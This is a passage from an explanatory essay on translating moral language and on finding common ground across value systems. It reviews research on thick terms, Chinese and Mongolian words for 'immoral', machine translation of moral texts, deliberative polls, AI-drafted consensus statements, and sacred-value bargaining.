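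The company's agent could tell Ruth that real respect for the dead means a well-kept churchyard with a plaque. She has always approved of respect for the dead, so she may agree before she notices that the phrase no longer includes leaving the graves alone. A translator can do the same thing by accident when she uses a word of praise from her own language for a practice her readers have never seen.

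### Taking back the criticism

Willemsen and Reuter used a method from the philosopher Paul Grice to test whether the evaluation in thick words is part of their meaning or only implied. A speaker can usually take back something she only implied without contradicting herself. "There is the door, but I am not saying you should leave" is odd but consistent, while "Tom is a bachelor, but I am not saying he is unmarried" is a contradiction.

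They recruited 868 native English speakers online, taught them what "contradict" means, and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short test. Each participant read only one kind of remark by a speaker called Sally. In one remark, Sally called Amy rude and added that she wasn't saying anything negative about Amy. Participants rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

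| What Sally takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Something the situation implies | The chocolate is good value, so we should buy it | 2.70 |
| Something the wording usually implies | Zoe ate "some" of the cookies, so she left some | 3.04 |
| Praise of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was friendly | 5.98 |
| Praise of character | Amy is friendly | 6.22 |
| Criticism of character | Amy is rude | 7.21 |
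| Criticism of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was rude | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's meaning | A couch is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |

Using a thick word, which both describes and evaluates, and then taking back the evaluation sounded almost as contradictory as calling something a couch and then denying that it is furniture. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results support the view that evaluation is part of the word's meaning, although neither theory predicted them exactly.

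This is good evidence against treating the evaluation as an ordinary implication of the kind in the first two rows. It leaves open the subtler view that "rude" presupposes that such behaviour is bad, just as "Ruth has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke. A speaker can't easily take back what a sentence presupposes, even though it isn't the main point. The results are also compatible with McDowell's view.

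None of these theories had predicted that criticism would be harder to take back than praise. Willemsen and Reuter call this a polarity effect and found it in all six of their pairs of opposites. When the words described behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" only 5.12. Perhaps people can easily think of someone who was too honest, but not of someone who was cruel in a good way. The effect should then be weaker when the words describe character, since honesty is a good trait even if it sometimes leads to a tactless remark, but it was not significantly weaker. Alternatively, participants may have been partly rating Sally's manners, since someone who insults Amy and then denies having said anything negative seems to be dodging the blame.

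Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same asymmetry in thin words such as "good" and "bad". But *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. It combined the cancellation task with others, such as free association, so the asymmetry may depend on the task. Thick words also produced different results from descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant, so "rude" seems to be more than a description of something people dislike.

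English speakers find it so hard to separate the criticism from "rude" that Ruth's neighbour should have included it, whichever theory is right. But Mei's premise is about hidden connotations, and everybody hears this one. Willemsen and Reuter left out words tied to religion and sexual morality because people don't all share the values behind them, and those words are probably the hardest to translate. Their participants still disagreed widely about "honest", perhaps because some English speakers hear more praise in the word than others do, or perhaps only because they interpreted an odd sentence differently.

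### What people call immoral

Studies of the word "immoral" come closer to testing the premise. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the prompt "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The Chinese version used a negated form of *daode*, the usual dictionary word for morality. The researchers checked this choice with 47 bilingual students. Of the 16 who were asked for a Chinese word for "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all chose it over a word that can also mean "evil".

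Killing was among the ten most common examples in Canada and Australia, but the Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Students in mainland China more often wrote about uncivil behaviour, such as spitting in the street. The researchers then asked new students whether each of 26 kinds of behaviour from these lists was immoral, wrong but not best described as immoral, or not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting on a public street immoral and 42 per cent called killing a person immoral. Among the Canadians and Australians, the figures were 11 and 81 per cent.

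The other 58 per cent all said that killing was wrong and rejected only the word, but a reader who saw only the translated answers might conclude that many people in Beijing don't mind murder. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law, and *daode* as being about whether someone has a cultivated character. The researchers connect this with Confucian ethics, in which people develop their character through courteous behaviour in everyday life.

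In a further study, Americans and mainland Chinese rated how harmful and how uncivilised each of 26 behaviours was. The two groups largely agreed about harm, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. But the share of Americans who called a behaviour immoral correlated strongly with its harmfulness (0.92), while the share of Chinese who did so correlated much more strongly with its incivility (0.83) than with its harmfulness (0.27).

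The Hong Kong results support Mei best. Students there answered in Chinese and used the same word as students in Beijing, but their answers fell between those from Beijing and those from the West. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to the city's mixed heritage. A person from Hong Kong and a person from Beijing could therefore agree that someone is *bu daode* but have rather different offences in mind, even though no translation is involved.

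In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) looked for a Chinese word that matches "immoral" better than *bu daode*. They asked Americans, Lithuanians and mainland Chinese to list at least five immoral behaviours, and asked separate groups to list uncultured ones. Among the Americans, only stealing was in the ten most common answers to both questions. Among the Chinese, seven behaviours were in both top tens, including littering, spitting and being loud in public. Killing appeared on 82 per cent of the American lists of immoral behaviour and on one of the 57 Chinese lists.

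The researchers then tried two other Chinese words. For *bu lunli*, which scholars often use for "unethical", Chinese participants listed insults and fights, along with family offences such as adultery and failing in one's duty to one's parents. For *bu hefa*, which means "illegal", they listed stealing, rape, killing and cheating, four offences that Americans had put near the top of their list for "immoral". A Chinese speaker may therefore choose among several words where an English speaker uses one, depending on whether the offence is against public manners, the family or the law. A translator who always uses *bu daode* for "immoral" will sometimes make an accusation of murder sound like a complaint about public manners, such as littering.

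Mongolian had no equivalent of "morality" until the beginning of the Soviet era, when the term *yos surtakhuun* was deliberately introduced to translate the European idea, according to Berniūnas (2019) in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "teachings". The translation is a clear case of what Ricoeur called constructing comparables, and it worked in that ordinary Mongolians now use the term.

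But the new term didn't take on the European associations. Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students, to list behaviour that was or was not *yos surtakhuun*. Respect was the most common answer for moral behaviour and disrespect for immoral behaviour, while only two people mentioned killing. Lying, which the Americans also condemned, came second on the immoral list. A Mongolian friend told Berniūnas that lying is a way to show disrespect. If other Mongolians see it that way, they and the Americans condemn lying for partly different reasons, and a translator who compared only the lists would miss this difference. Berniūnas calls the evidence preliminary. Participants wrote only about three items each, at the end of a longer questionnaire, and older people or herders might answer differently.

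### What a list can show

A listing task shows what comes to mind first. People in London asked to list birds would probably write "pigeon" and "robin", and few would write "penguin", though they all know a penguin is a bird. Likewise, a student in Shanghai who leaves killing off her list may still think it is *bu daode*. She may have thought of things she had seen that week.

The 26 behaviours that Buchtel and colleagues showed to students are better evidence, because they included killing and most of the students in Beijing still preferred another description for it. Even so, people sometimes reject a word because it is too weak. A newspaper that called a massacre "inconsiderate" would shock its readers, even though none of them thinks a massacre is considerate.

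Lists also don't show whether two groups mean different things by a word or have different beliefs about the same thing. Schroeter and colleagues argued that this depends partly on which corrections people would accept. A researcher could tell the students in Beijing that killing shows a worse character than spitting, and ask whether *bu daode* therefore applies to killing. If they said they had been wrong to withhold the word, their meaning may be closer to the English one than their first answers suggest. If they said the researcher didn't understand Chinese, it probably isn't.

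Dranseika and colleagues defend their method by arguing that psychologists have long used lists to study how people organise concepts, not only how they use words. They also mention another of their studies, which described various offences without using a word for "immoral". Even so, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to treat breaches of convention as moral matters. This is a stronger argument because the result doesn't depend on a correct translation of "immoral".

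Berniūnas quotes a broader conclusion by the philosopher Edouard Machery, as do Dranseika and colleagues. Machery thinks every language has words for "ought" and for "good" and "bad", but not every language distinguishes moral norms from other norms, so he doubts that this distinction is a basic part of human thought. If he is right, people who have to settle something together can discuss it without the word "moral". A mediator at a hearing about Ruth's field can ask what the company ought not to do there, and what would be bad about it. She will have more trouble with words for ownership and authority, as the translators of the Treaty of Waitangi did.

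### Moral texts in machine translation

Much of the recent evidence about translation comes from researchers who want to study moral language in millions of posts and articles. Many of them use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People label texts with these five concerns, and a program called a classifier learns to predict the labels. Most of the labelled texts are in English, so researchers want to know whether machine translation can make the method work in other languages.

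Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, translated Chinese news sentences into English with Google Translate and then ran English classifiers on them. They compared the results with labels from native Chinese speakers, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses a moral concern or flags one that isn't there. The best classifier scored 0.72 on care but only 0.21 on loyalty, slightly below the 0.23 expected from random guessing.

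Cheng and Hale read a sample of the mistakes and found that the software had translated idioms too literally, including a phrase for faking an accident to get compensation. Another sentence was translated to mean that someone would "look towards" a person, where a Chinese reader would understand that he was favouring that person. Political euphemisms also lost their context, so an English reader could not tell that a sentence was about the conduct of civil servants.

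Cheng and Hale also trained Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, to label the Chinese sentences without translating them. The overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.74, and the loyalty score rose to 0.72. The model handled idioms better but still had trouble with filial piety, the Confucian duty to respect and care for one's parents. Native speakers tended to label it as authority, while the model often labeled it only as care.

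Translation isn't the only cause of the low scores. A Chinese dictionary of moral words, which needs no translation, did slightly worse overall than the best English classifier. Llama also improved when Cheng and Hale trained it on English texts translated into Chinese with Google Translate, so those texts must have kept enough of their moral content to be useful.

Skórski reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (May 2026). He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate into Polish about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter that were already labelled for moral concerns such as care and authority. Skórski then trained one simple classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish, and compared how well they recovered the labels. On the Reddit posts, the English classifier ranked a post about care above one that wasn't 85.0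 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the Polish one. The gap was largest for authority, at less than two percentage points on each platform.

The two studies differed in their languages, their translation systems and whose labels they counted as correct. Cheng and Hale wanted to predict how Chinese readers understood Chinese sentences. Skórski kept the labels that annotators had given the English posts, and no Polish reader labelled the translations, a limitation Skórski acknowledges. The Polish translations therefore contain enough clues to predict how annotators classified the English originals, but Polish readers might classify the translations differently.

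### Why a classifier can succeed when a connotation is lost

Suppose a program translates Ruth's sentence "You don't sell your dead" into a Polish sentence that means "Trade in human remains is inappropriate". A classifier might label both sentences as sanctity, because a mention of the dead is a strong clue, and the translation would then get full marks. But Ruth would not recognise it, because she was talking about her own relatives and what she owes them, and the Polish sentence sounds like a health regulation.

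One of Skórski's examples shows a smaller loss of this kind. In an English post, the writer asked whether they were wrong for "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple, and Claude translated the phrase with a much cruder Polish verb. A Polish reader may therefore think worse of the writer, even if the label stays the same.

Five labels are also too few to capture most connotations. A classifier for care or loyalty, for example, isn't designed to distinguish "firm" from "pig-headed". To find out whether a connotation survived translation, researchers would have to ask readers of both versions what they think the speaker approves of and will do next. They could also repeat Willemsen and Reuter's experiment in both languages to see whether the criticism is equally hard to take back. Bilingual readers could say whether people in each community would sincerely use the sentence, which was MacIntyre's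 concern about "Londonderry".

### The same dilemma in another language

A language model can also give a different moral verdict when a dilemma is translated. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given it in Chinese.

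The language in which a model writes out its reasoning can affect its moral verdicts more than the language of the story it is judging. Li and colleagues varied the two separately, giving nine models 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the story moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while changing the language of the reasoning moved it by 7.2. The Chinese dilemmas gave similar figures, and the pattern held when the researchers translated the stories with Google Translate instead of a language model.

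So the loss of a word from the story explains less of the change than one might expect. The models also ranked moral considerations in much the same order in both languages, though most were more lenient in Chinese, for reasons that are unclear. Their reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, and the researchers told them to think as native Chinese speakers, which may have encouraged them to role-play. Li and colleagues add that people, too, can judge a dilemma differently in a foreign language.

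Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found little sign that models whose verdicts change with the language are adopting the values of its speakers. They tested 13 models in six languages, partly on dilemmas for which native speakers of each language had supplied the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those answers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. In its explanations, the model that did best overall relied mainly on weighing consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty came first.

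These models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better. But fluent Hindi is not evidence that a model judges as Hindi speakers do. If the company's agent wants to know how his offer for a burial ground would sound to a family in Delhi, a model can draft it in Hindi, but he should then ask someone from Delhi what the draft implies.

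## What experiments show about debate, listening and persuasion

Suppose Ruth and Daniel spend a day discussing whether the Harts may sell their burial ground, and a researcher wants to know what this achieved. She could ask whether Daniel has changed his mind about the sale, whether he thinks better of Ruth, or whether they will both sign a joint statement. She could also ask whether Daniel now counts a duty to the dead as a reason against the sale, even if he thinks the daughter's operation outweighs it. Only this last question is about whether they share a reason, and researchers hardly ever ask it.

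Their experiments are still relevant to what Sen and Ricoeur expected. If public debate can produce reasons that both sides accept, people should at least leave a fair debate knowing more of the other side's reasons. If people must understand each other's convictions first, hearing about someone's life should have an effect that argument alone does not.

### A day of debate in Omagh

Most children in Northern Ireland go to schools that are mainly Catholic or mainly Protestant. By 2007 the number of children was falling, and schools were under pressure to share classes or merge. On 27 January that year, researchers brought parents from both communities together in Omagh, where a car bomb had killed 29 people in 1998. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* calls the event the first deliberative poll in a deeply divided society.

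A deliberative poll asks a random sample of people for their opinions, gives them information and a chance to talk, and then asks them again. Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland* describes one in which 565 parents answered the first questionnaire. About 125 of them came for the day after receiving briefing papers that presented both sides. They talked in small groups, questioned a panel of experts and filled in the questionnaire again.

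*Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) gives several good reasons to expect little from this, including the worry that each side would treat the other's arguments as cover for self-interest. The parents' answers suggest that this suspicion faded. *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), a presentation by the three universities that ran the project, reports that 33 per cent of Catholics thought Protestants were open to reason before the event and 56 per cent thought so afterwards. Among Protestants, the share who thought Catholics were open to reason rose from 37 to 46 per cent, and the share who thought them trustworthy rose from 47 to 62 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect which parents chose to come.

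Their opinions about mixing children changed less. Support rose from 60 to 72 per cent for partnerships between neighbouring schools, but hardly changed for teaching pupils in mixed classes (79 to 80 per cent) and fell slightly for more integrated schools (72 to 69 per cent).

The Omagh event also produced one of the few direct measures of how many reasons people can give for each side of an issue. *How Can You Think That?* (2013), a draft paper on the event, describes how researchers asked people to list up to five reasons that supporters of a proposal would give and up to five that its opponents would give. Each person did this for four proposals, completing eight lists. A control group of 150 people who had not attended did the same about a month after the event. The table gives the average number of reasons listed for the two proposals about religion, and for all eight lists together.

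| Reasons listed | Control group | Participants, same day | Participants, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For schools with a balance of Catholics and Protestants | 1.27 | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| Against such schools | 1.35 | 2.03 | 1.69 |
| For sometimes teaching both in one classroom | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| Against doing so | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| All eight lists | 8.04 | 11.03 | 9.43 |

On the day of the event, participants listed about three more reasons than the control group. A month later, more than half of this difference had disappeared, either because participants had forgotten reasons or because they put less effort into the second survey. The remaining difference was too small for a simple comparison to rule out chance, although it was clearer once the researchers adjusted for education and knowledge. The researchers had not asked for reasons before the event, so they could not measure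 how much any one parent had learned.

The organisers had assigned parents to small groups at random, and those in groups with more varied opinions listed more reasons afterwards, as Sen would expect. But all the participants were local parents, so the poll did not test open impartiality, which would also have included people from elsewhere.

People can list a reason without accepting it. According to the paper, parents who had wondered how anyone could hold the opposite view could now see how, though most would still have disagreed with it. In Sen's terms, this is comprehension. Opinions clearly changed on only one of the four proposals, balanced schools, which participants came to view more favourably. The researchers checked whether learning more reasons explained this change and found no sign that it did.

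Omagh was also an easier case than it looks, because Catholics and Protestants held similar views about these school policies. A parent could therefore hear the arguments against her own opinion from someone of her own religion. In *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, Pow and Garry studied a question on which the two communities are opposed, whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland. They compared 49 people who spent a day on that question in March 2019 with 75 people who had spent two weekends discussing care for the elderly.

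Over 90 per cent of each group said the discussion was respectful, and those who discussed the border agreed with this more strongly. Of those who discussed care, 63 per cent said the other participants had changed their own views, but 55 per cent of those who discussed the border said this had not happened to them. The two events differed in length as well as subject, and neither could decide anything, which may have helped people stay polite. Still, the result fits what Sen says about lasting disagreements, in that people can argue well about such a question without changing their opinions.

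### Saying what the other side thinks

The researchers in Omagh counted the reasons people listed, but did not ask people on the other side whether they recognised those reasons as their own. One common answer was that people who wanted separate schools were prejudiced, which few of those people would have given as their reason.

In 2011 the American economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test. He adapted it from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person. Someone passes Caplan's "ideological Turing test" if she can state her opponents' view so well that they take her for one of their own.

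In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford report a British version of the test, which measures how well people can state their opponents' case. They recruited 1,200 people, 200 from each side of three disputes, and asked them for reasons for and against their own position. People on the other side then rated the reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with her reasons for their position at least as much as with reasons given by people who held it. Many participants passed in each of the three disputes. Those who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though the study cannot show whether understanding made them kinder or the other way round.

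People do worse when they have to guess how strongly opponents hold their values. In 2012 the psychologists Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked about 2,200 Americans to answer a questionnaire on moral concerns, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated how far apart the two sides were, and liberals exaggerated most. So people may know what their opponents say and still misjudge how much those opponents care about fairness or loyalty.

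Daniel could pass Caplan's test without understanding Ruth very well. He has heard her say that you don't sell your dead, and if he wrote that down, she would accept it. MacIntyre's account of learning a language suggests the harder test of asking Daniel what Ruth would say about a case they haven't discussed. If he predicted that she would let the Lowes move their graves away from the river, and could say why, he would have grasped more than her slogan. The British study also involved people who shared a language and a country, so it provides little evidence on whether an English lawyer could state a Lagos elder's view.

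### A machine that drafts common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether a computer program could write statements that people who disagreed with each other would endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after Habermas's idea that people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part.

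A typical group of five considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each privately wrote a short opinion with reasons. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The program used these predictions to simulate an election and sent the group the drafts that did best. The members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the program then revised it.

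To compare the program with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 other groups to act as mediator. The mediators earned a bonus for every statement of theirs that the group preferred. They had some training but were not professionals. The groups preferred the program's statement 56 per cent of the time.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When other groups only read and rated one another's opinions, their scores did not change. This result is useful to both Sen's critics and his defenders because it suggests that people need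 to do something with the other side's views, not just hear them.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

It is less clear what people were agreeing to. In about 60 per cent of rounds, participants said that their view had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought. The program may have put their view better than they could, or the statement may have been broad enough to fit several views, as "conscience" was in the Universal Declaration. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because they think it a fair outcome of the process, without fully agreeing with it.

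A researcher could find out by asking each person who endorsed a statement which of its reasons they accept and what they think it implies in a new case. Most people would have endorsed the rule about burial grounds until the Harts wanted to sell.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the study did not measure whether people came to understand or respect those they disagreed with, and asks whether the program only finds "a linguistic compromise". Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the program gives people a secondary role. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that people may trust the program because they misunderstand its design and think it more objective than it is.

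A follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, raises a problem that matters more for disputes between value systems. The program has to predict what each person would accept, and it may do this less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or whose first language isn't English. The votes it casts for them in the simulated election would then partly misrepresent their views. The mediator who suggested "sentimental value" to Ruth let her reject the phrase before he wrote it down. In the Habermas Machine, people get that chance only when they criticise the winning draft, so it would be unwise to leave that step out.

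*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a test of AI-assisted drafting in a much harder setting. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders first held separate dialogues, in Hebrew and in Arabic, and then worked together on statements of common ground. Their red lines partly overlapped before they met. The Israeli Jews listed talk of deporting Palestinians, and the Palestinians listed calls for forced displacement. The joint statements were an achievement at a time when many people expected nothing from such a dialogue. But peacebuilders are unusual, so their agreement does not show that either public would sign the statements.

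Later experiments have used AI to help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Others reflected alone or not at all. Discussions after the chatbot scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which covers such things as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after no reflection and 0.27 higher than those after reflecting alone, and the effect was largest in groups that disagreed.

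If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random discussion that followed the chatbot would score higher than a random one from the other condition about 59 times in 100. Participants also reported that they understood their opponents' reasoning better, but nobody checked this with the opponents. The result gives Ricoeur and Mei some support, because people argued better after working out what they themselves thought, but it does not show that they had learned anyone else's moral vocabulary.

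Conversation with a language model can also change opinions directly. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment with 4,088 Americans, some participants discussed policy questions with a model for about ten minutes. Their opinions tended to shift in the same directions as those of people in earlier deliberative polls. This is reassuring if one trusts the polls, but again the result concerns attitudes, and a person may reach the same conclusion as a group of parents without hearing any of their reasons.

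Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason not to replace human debaters with language models, even though this would be cheaper. He took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with a language model that started from that person's answer. The model groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, depending on the kind of model. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not have memorised the solution, the models built for step-by-step reasoning agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. An official who used such a simulation to predict how a village would settle a land dispute would probably overestimate how much the villagers would agree.

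### Stories on the doorstep

Ricoeur hoped that peoples who exchanged memories would understand each other's convictions. The closest thing to a large test of this idea comes from American canvassers who went door to door trying to reduce prejudice. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters.

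In the first experiment, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to two groups of voters about immigrants living in the country without permission. They asked each voter for an opinion, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. With one group they also exchanged stories. A canvasser might describe an immigrant she knew, then ask the voter about "a time when someone showed [them] compassion" when they needed it. She listened without criticising anything the voter said, however hostile. A third group had a short chat about something unrelated.

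Voters then filled in a seemingly unconnected series of surveys, the last three to six months later. The table shows how much their attitudes changed compared with those of voters who had the unrelated chat. It includes the two later experiments, which were about transgender people.

| Subject | What the conversation included | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02, no clear effect |
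| Immigrants | Arguments and an exchange of stories | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Arguments, an exchange of stories and stories on video | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Arguments and stories on video only | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Arguments and an exchange of stories | 0.04 |

These figures include people who opened the door and then ended the conversation, so the effect on those who kept talking was somewhat larger, though still small. With an effect of 0.08, a voter who had heard stories would be more favourable than one who had not about 52 times in 100. In the immigration experiment, the average share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. The change was still detectable after about four months, whereas most short political conversations have no lasting effect.

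The immigration experiment is the best evidence that listening adds something to argument, because the arguments were the same in both groups. The conversations with stories averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for those without, but Kalla and Broockman did not find that longer conversations worked better in their next experiment. However, voters who only watched videos of other people's stories changed as much as those who also told their own, so the exchange itself may not be what changes minds. In a later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman separate several uses of stories and find support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about another person's experience.

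The finding that arguments alone had no effect is compatible with Sen's view. A stranger's talking points on a doorstep are not much like the public scrutiny he had in mind, in which people answer back and hear from many sides.

The experiment also differs somewhat from what Ricoeur wanted. Ricoeur's host takes in a stranger's words and lets them alter his own language. The canvassers had come to change the voters' minds. They hoped the stories would lead voters to conclusions that contradicted what the voters had said at the start, and Kalla and Broockman measured only the voters' attitudes. A canvasser could listen kindly for eleven minutes, keep all her own opinions, and still have done her job. The company's agent could use the same method to get Ruth's signature, by asking about her grandmother and telling her about his own.

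Researchers have begun to ask whether a program can speak for the absent side. A 2026 paper introduces *GroupEnvoy*, an agent that joins a group's discussion and voices the views of an opposing group, based on what that group's members said in their own discussion. For comparison, other participants read the same material as a document. Attitudes improved in both conditions, and the agent had no statistically significant advantage, although the researchers think some of the differences were large enough to be worth pursuing. People who cannot meet the other side may therefore gain a good deal just from reading what its members said.

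*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who argued for their own side against an AI partner with people who argued for the other side, and found different effects on their attitudes to opponents. Those who defended their own view felt more empathy straight away, perhaps because the partner laid out the counterarguments clearly. The people in the non-AI condition worked alone, so the study cannot show whether a human partner would have worked as well.

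### Borrowing the other side's values

A speaker can also keep her conclusion and support it with a reason her listener already accepts, which psychologists call moral reframing. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave American conservatives one of two arguments for same-sex marriage. Some read an appeal to fairness and equal rights, and others read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans who contribute to their country. Those who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage more. Liberals were more willing to support military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality.

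People seldom argue from their listeners' values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered a prize for the best one. Sixty-nine per cent appealed to liberal values such as fairness, and only 9 per cent to values more typical of conservatives, such as loyalty. Among conservatives who tried to persuade liberals to make English the official language, 8 per cent appealed to liberal values. Sen's reformers have to put new proposals in their listeners' terms. If people find this hard even within one country and one language, the reformers need a skill that most people lack or do not think of using.

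Feinberg and Willer measured opinions soon after people had read a short text, so their results give little indication of how long the change lasts. In 2022 Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues published three experiments in which a total of more than 4,700 Americans read moral or practical arguments against technologies such as crime surveillance. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also led them to see the issue in more moral terms and made them less willing to compromise. A mediator who wins someone over by appealing to loyalty may therefore find that person harder to bargain with afterwards.

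Reframing does not by itself give two people a shared reason. Suppose Ruth wants Helen, the water engineer, to vote against the Harts' sale, and tells her that digging up the graves could pollute the wells. The claim is true, and Helen votes with her. But Ruth hardly cares about the wells, and Helen still sees nothing wrong with selling a grave, so when the company promises to seal the coffins, Ruth loses her support. Wollstonecraft's appeal to the rights of men was different because she believed in those rights herself. An argument can leave both sides with the same reason when the speaker holds the value she appeals to.

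### Offers that make things worse

Some convictions are not open to this kind of bargaining. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other material benefits, whether or not those people are religious. Ruth's refusal to sell her dead is an example.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied such values among about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. They asked each person to react to an imaginary peace deal that required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return to homes in what is now Israel. Some people saw only this deal. Others saw it with an added benefit, such as money or a life free of violence. A third group saw it with a symbolic concession, in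 which the other side also gave up something it held sacred or recognised the justice of a claim.

The added benefit softened opposition to the deal among people who did not regard the issue as sacred. It made those who did angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The symbolic concession made this second group less angry and less supportive of violence, though it involved no money. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues later found a similar backlash against material incentives among a minority of Iranians who treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred.

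People were reacting to imaginary deals, and those who were less angry about a deal would not necessarily have agreed to it. Even so, the finding counts against the view that disputes over land are always really about price. If the company's agent doubles his offer each time Ruth says no, he may be showing her that he has not understood her. He would do better to begin by admitting that the graves are not for sale. The finding also supports Ricoeur's claim that people need to have their convictions recognised before they can discuss terms, but not the further claim that recognition leads to common reasons. A settler may be calmer because the Palestinians have lost something too, without accepting any of their reasons.

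Some people who say "never" are bargaining and would see a better offer as an improvement. The agent cannot tell in advance whether Ruth is one of them, but he might find out by asking what she would think of a neighbour who took the money.

People who are offered a symbolic gesture can recognize that it is not enough on its own. In a 2009 article for The New York Times, Atran and Ginges described putting similar proposals to political leaders. Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, grew angry when they suggested American aid in exchange for giving up the right of return, and replied that "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for 1948, but called it only a beginning, because people had lost their houses and land and somebody would have to do something about that.

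## When one side's language governs: the Treaty of Waitangi and land claims

The parents who met in Omagh spoke the same language, and neither side ran the meeting. People who claim land from a colonial government rarely have those advantages. The government has usually set up the court, written its rules of evidence and appointed its judges, and the claimants have to ask for their land in words those judges already use. In the 1980s the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard and the anthropologist Talal Asad each tried to explain what goes wrong when people translate under these conditions.

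### What a court has no way to hear

Lyotard calls this problem a *differend*, an ordinary French word for a dispute. In his definition, quoted in Mendenhall's *Lyotard's Differend and Torts* (2011), a differend occurs when someone settles a conflict "in the idiom of one of the parties" and the wrong the other party suffered can't be expressed in that idiom. The injured party becomes a victim by losing the means to argue. Lyotard contrasts this with a litigation, where one rule of judgement fits both sides' arguments, in the opening paragraph of his book, which the architecture site Architexturez reproduces.

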